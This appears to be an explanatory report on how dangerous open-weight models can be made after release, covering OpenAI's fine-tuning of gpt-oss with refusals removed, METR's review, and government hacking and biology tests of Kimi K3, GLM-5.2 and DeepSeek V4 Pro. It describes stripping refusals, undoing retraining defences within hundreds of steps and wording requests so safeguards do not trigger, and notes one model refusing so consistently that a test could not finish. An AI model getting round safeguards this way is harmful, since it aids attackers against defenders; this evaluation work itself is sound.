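For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag contests, in which a player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. They also used five simulated computer networks, where an attack takes many steps. The extra training raised the score on professional-level contests slightly, but the increase could be due to chance, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On the simulated networks, no model, including o3, completed any attack without hints.

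Much of the improvement in biology had come from removing refusals and from searching the web, but neither helped on the hacking tasks. The original model had never refused these tasks, and the fine-tuned one did not try to search in 74% of its attempts. It failed mostly for reasons that have little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a good approach too early.

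In a distillation experiment, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful transcripts from an internal precursor of o3, then tried again after gpt-oss had paraphrased the transcripts. Neither attempt improved its contest scores. This is the study's only direct evidence on whether a stronger teacher would make the released model more dangerous, and it is only partly reassuring. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, so transcripts from a somewhat better OpenAI model may have had little to add. WEFT's largest student also scored below Alibaba's own version of the same model. And results with a teacher that predates o3 are weak evidence of what a teacher from late 2026 could do.

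Other methods of improving the model's performance raised its score by at most four percentage points. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each problem to solve 75% of those in the professional contests. Someone privately searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

### How much room later training leaves

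An older experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is consistent with OpenAI's cybersecurity results. In March 2024 METR measured how much GPT-4 improved as an agent after pretraining. The 195 tasks included simple programming, server repairs and questions that required web research. Straight after pretraining, GPT-4 completed 5% of them, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%. METR puts the gain at 26 percentage points before rounding, about as much as the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

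METR then tried to improve the released version further with better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose another 8 points, to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it competently as an agent. However, METR's staff had spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained version, which may have made OpenAI's contribution look too large. They also had no access to the weights, and someone who did might have gained more than 8 points.

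The tool-using student models of 2026 suggest that METR's conclusion holds only for work the developer has already covered. In ToolSpace, training on Kimi K3's transcripts raised the smaller student's score by nearly 38 points on office workflows but by less than one on legal work. Neither GPT-4 in 2024 nor gpt-oss in 2025 improved like that. If a developer's training has left some hazardous skill undeveloped, training on a good teacher's outputs might bring it out quickly, and the model's general score would not show this. In 2024 METR advised leaving a safety margin for later improvements, but it is hard to say how large that margin should be when the gains vary so much within a single study.

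### The release and METR's review

OpenAI released the weights, and Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision. They found that the fine-tuned model was weaker than o3 overall and added little to the biological capabilities of existing open models. They describe the results as noisy and list ways a real attacker might do better, including larger training sets and software better suited to the task.

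OpenAI had asked METR and other outsiders to review its methods beforehand. METR, which published an account of its part in October 2025, made 17 recommendations: seven on bringing out the model's full ability, six on further tests, three requests for information and one on reducing the risk. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted eight as implemented and one as partly addressed.

METR considered six of the 17 recommendations urgent, and OpenAI carried out five. For example, it fixed a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' abilities, and it gave results for a version of gpt-oss with only its refusals removed, which helps show whether a model can't do a task or is refusing to. OpenAI only partly met the sixth, a request for clear criteria for the High threshold. It said it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

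That omission matters a good deal because the finding that gpt-oss was safe to release rests largely on the model being weaker than o3, and an outsider can't tell how close o3 was to the risk threshold. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, with ProtocolQA the exception.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. Much open-model development works this way, with one group starting from another's student model. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to show OpenAI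 its post before publication. It removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, and says its conclusions did not change.

### Tests of leading open models in 2026

Despite these gaps, OpenAI did more than its competitors. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, it published results on 35 benchmarks, but none covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or safety, as the blogger scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Most of what is known about the risks of the leading Chinese models comes from two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

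DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why outside testing is useful even for measuring capability. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) added its own tests, some of them not public, and found the model closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a set of difficult hacking contests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored an estimated 32%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. The evaluation did not cover safeguards.

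The safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, depended heavily on how a request was worded. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that requested working attacks on known software flaws without giving a reason. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it was compared with. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, used a different set of tasks and recorded no refusals from GLM-5.2 in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

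UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released. Moonshot opened the model to users on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July, and the joint assessment was published on 23 July. In one exercise, models attacked a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. The network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so a well-protected company would be a much harder target.

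A second test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run any code on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

None of these tests repeats what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals in place and calls the misuse results a lower bound, since anyone hosting the weights can remove the refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro probably underestimate both models slightly, because the institute made no special effort to improve their performance. Leaving the refusals in place may matter little for hacking, where the models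 hardly refused anyway, but it could matter more in biology, where removing refusals changed the gpt-oss results so much.

### Releasing in stages

Z.ai was more careful with its next model, GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws. In August 2026 it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work while selected security companies used the model in controlled settings. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights after the two weeks, under a licence that lets anyone modify them. The company acknowledged that it could not then control how people changed or used the model.

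Delaying release gives the developer time to find problems while it can still withhold the weights, and gives defenders time to fix some flaws. It doesn't stop people from later training the model on the outputs of a teacher model that appears six months after release. Preventing that requires protections built into the weights that survive further training, which researchers can't yet produce reliably. Casper and colleagues report that defences against retraining often withstand thousands of training examples in their inventors' own tests, but that outside testers have undone even the best within several hundred training steps. Such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

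Leaving hazardous subjects out of the pretraining data looks more promising, because a student can't easily recover knowledge it never had. Some experiments with this approach have sharply reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks, though OpenAI's milder filtering did not. A model without the knowledge can still use a scientific paper that someone puts in its prompt. Casper and colleagues list distillation among the changes known to weaken a model's safety, and note that nobody has yet tested it as a deliberate attack on these defences.

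### Added risk and total risk

OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss mainly by arguing that it added little risk. If an attacker can already download DeepSeek R1, withholding a similar model protects nobody and deprives everyone else of its benefits. Nobody can recall the older weights, so attackers will always have that alternative. The argument is sound for a single release, provided the developer compares the worst each model can be made to do, not just the models as released.

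Judging each model only by the risk it adds beyond existing open models can miss risk that builds up over a series of releases. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of some dangerous skill, and a score of 60 would seriously worry experts. Five developers then each release a model four points better than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its model added little, but the fifth model scores 60. Wallace and colleagues make the same point and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

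Two models with equal scores on release day may improve by very different amounts when distillation uses a better teacher, so a release that seems to add nothing could still give attackers a better starting point. Wallace and colleagues mention that their comparison of scores leaves out ease of fine-tuning, among other factors.

The baseline has risen quickly. In August 2025, no model in OpenAI's study could complete an attack on its simulated networks without hints. By December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model, published by Moonshot in November, had matched a leading closed model from June on three new and better-defended networks. A developer with an equally capable model can now argue that releasing it would add almost nothing to what is already available, which would have been plainly false a few months earlier.

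### What open weights are good for

Releasing a model's weights creates a lasting risk of misuse, but it also has lasting benefits. According to AISI, organisations can run an open model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it because nobody can withdraw it. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, including AISI's own. Most of the experiments on refusals and hidden traits in student models would have been impossible without them.

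Open models can also help defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the safeguards on American models blocked its requests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because hospitals can't adapt within a week the way criminal groups can. The low price of open models helps both attackers and defenders. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI treats the months by which open models trail closed ones as time for defenders to prepare, which is useful only if they have access to the closed models and act on what they find.

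In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and argues that the United States should develop safer ones or lose the field to China. If companies and universities built on a safer American model, its safeguards would reach many ordinary users. Such a model would do much less to prevent deliberate harm, because attackers can choose whichever weights are easiest to misuse. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models has so far not covered open ones, which leaves each developer to decide how much to test before release.
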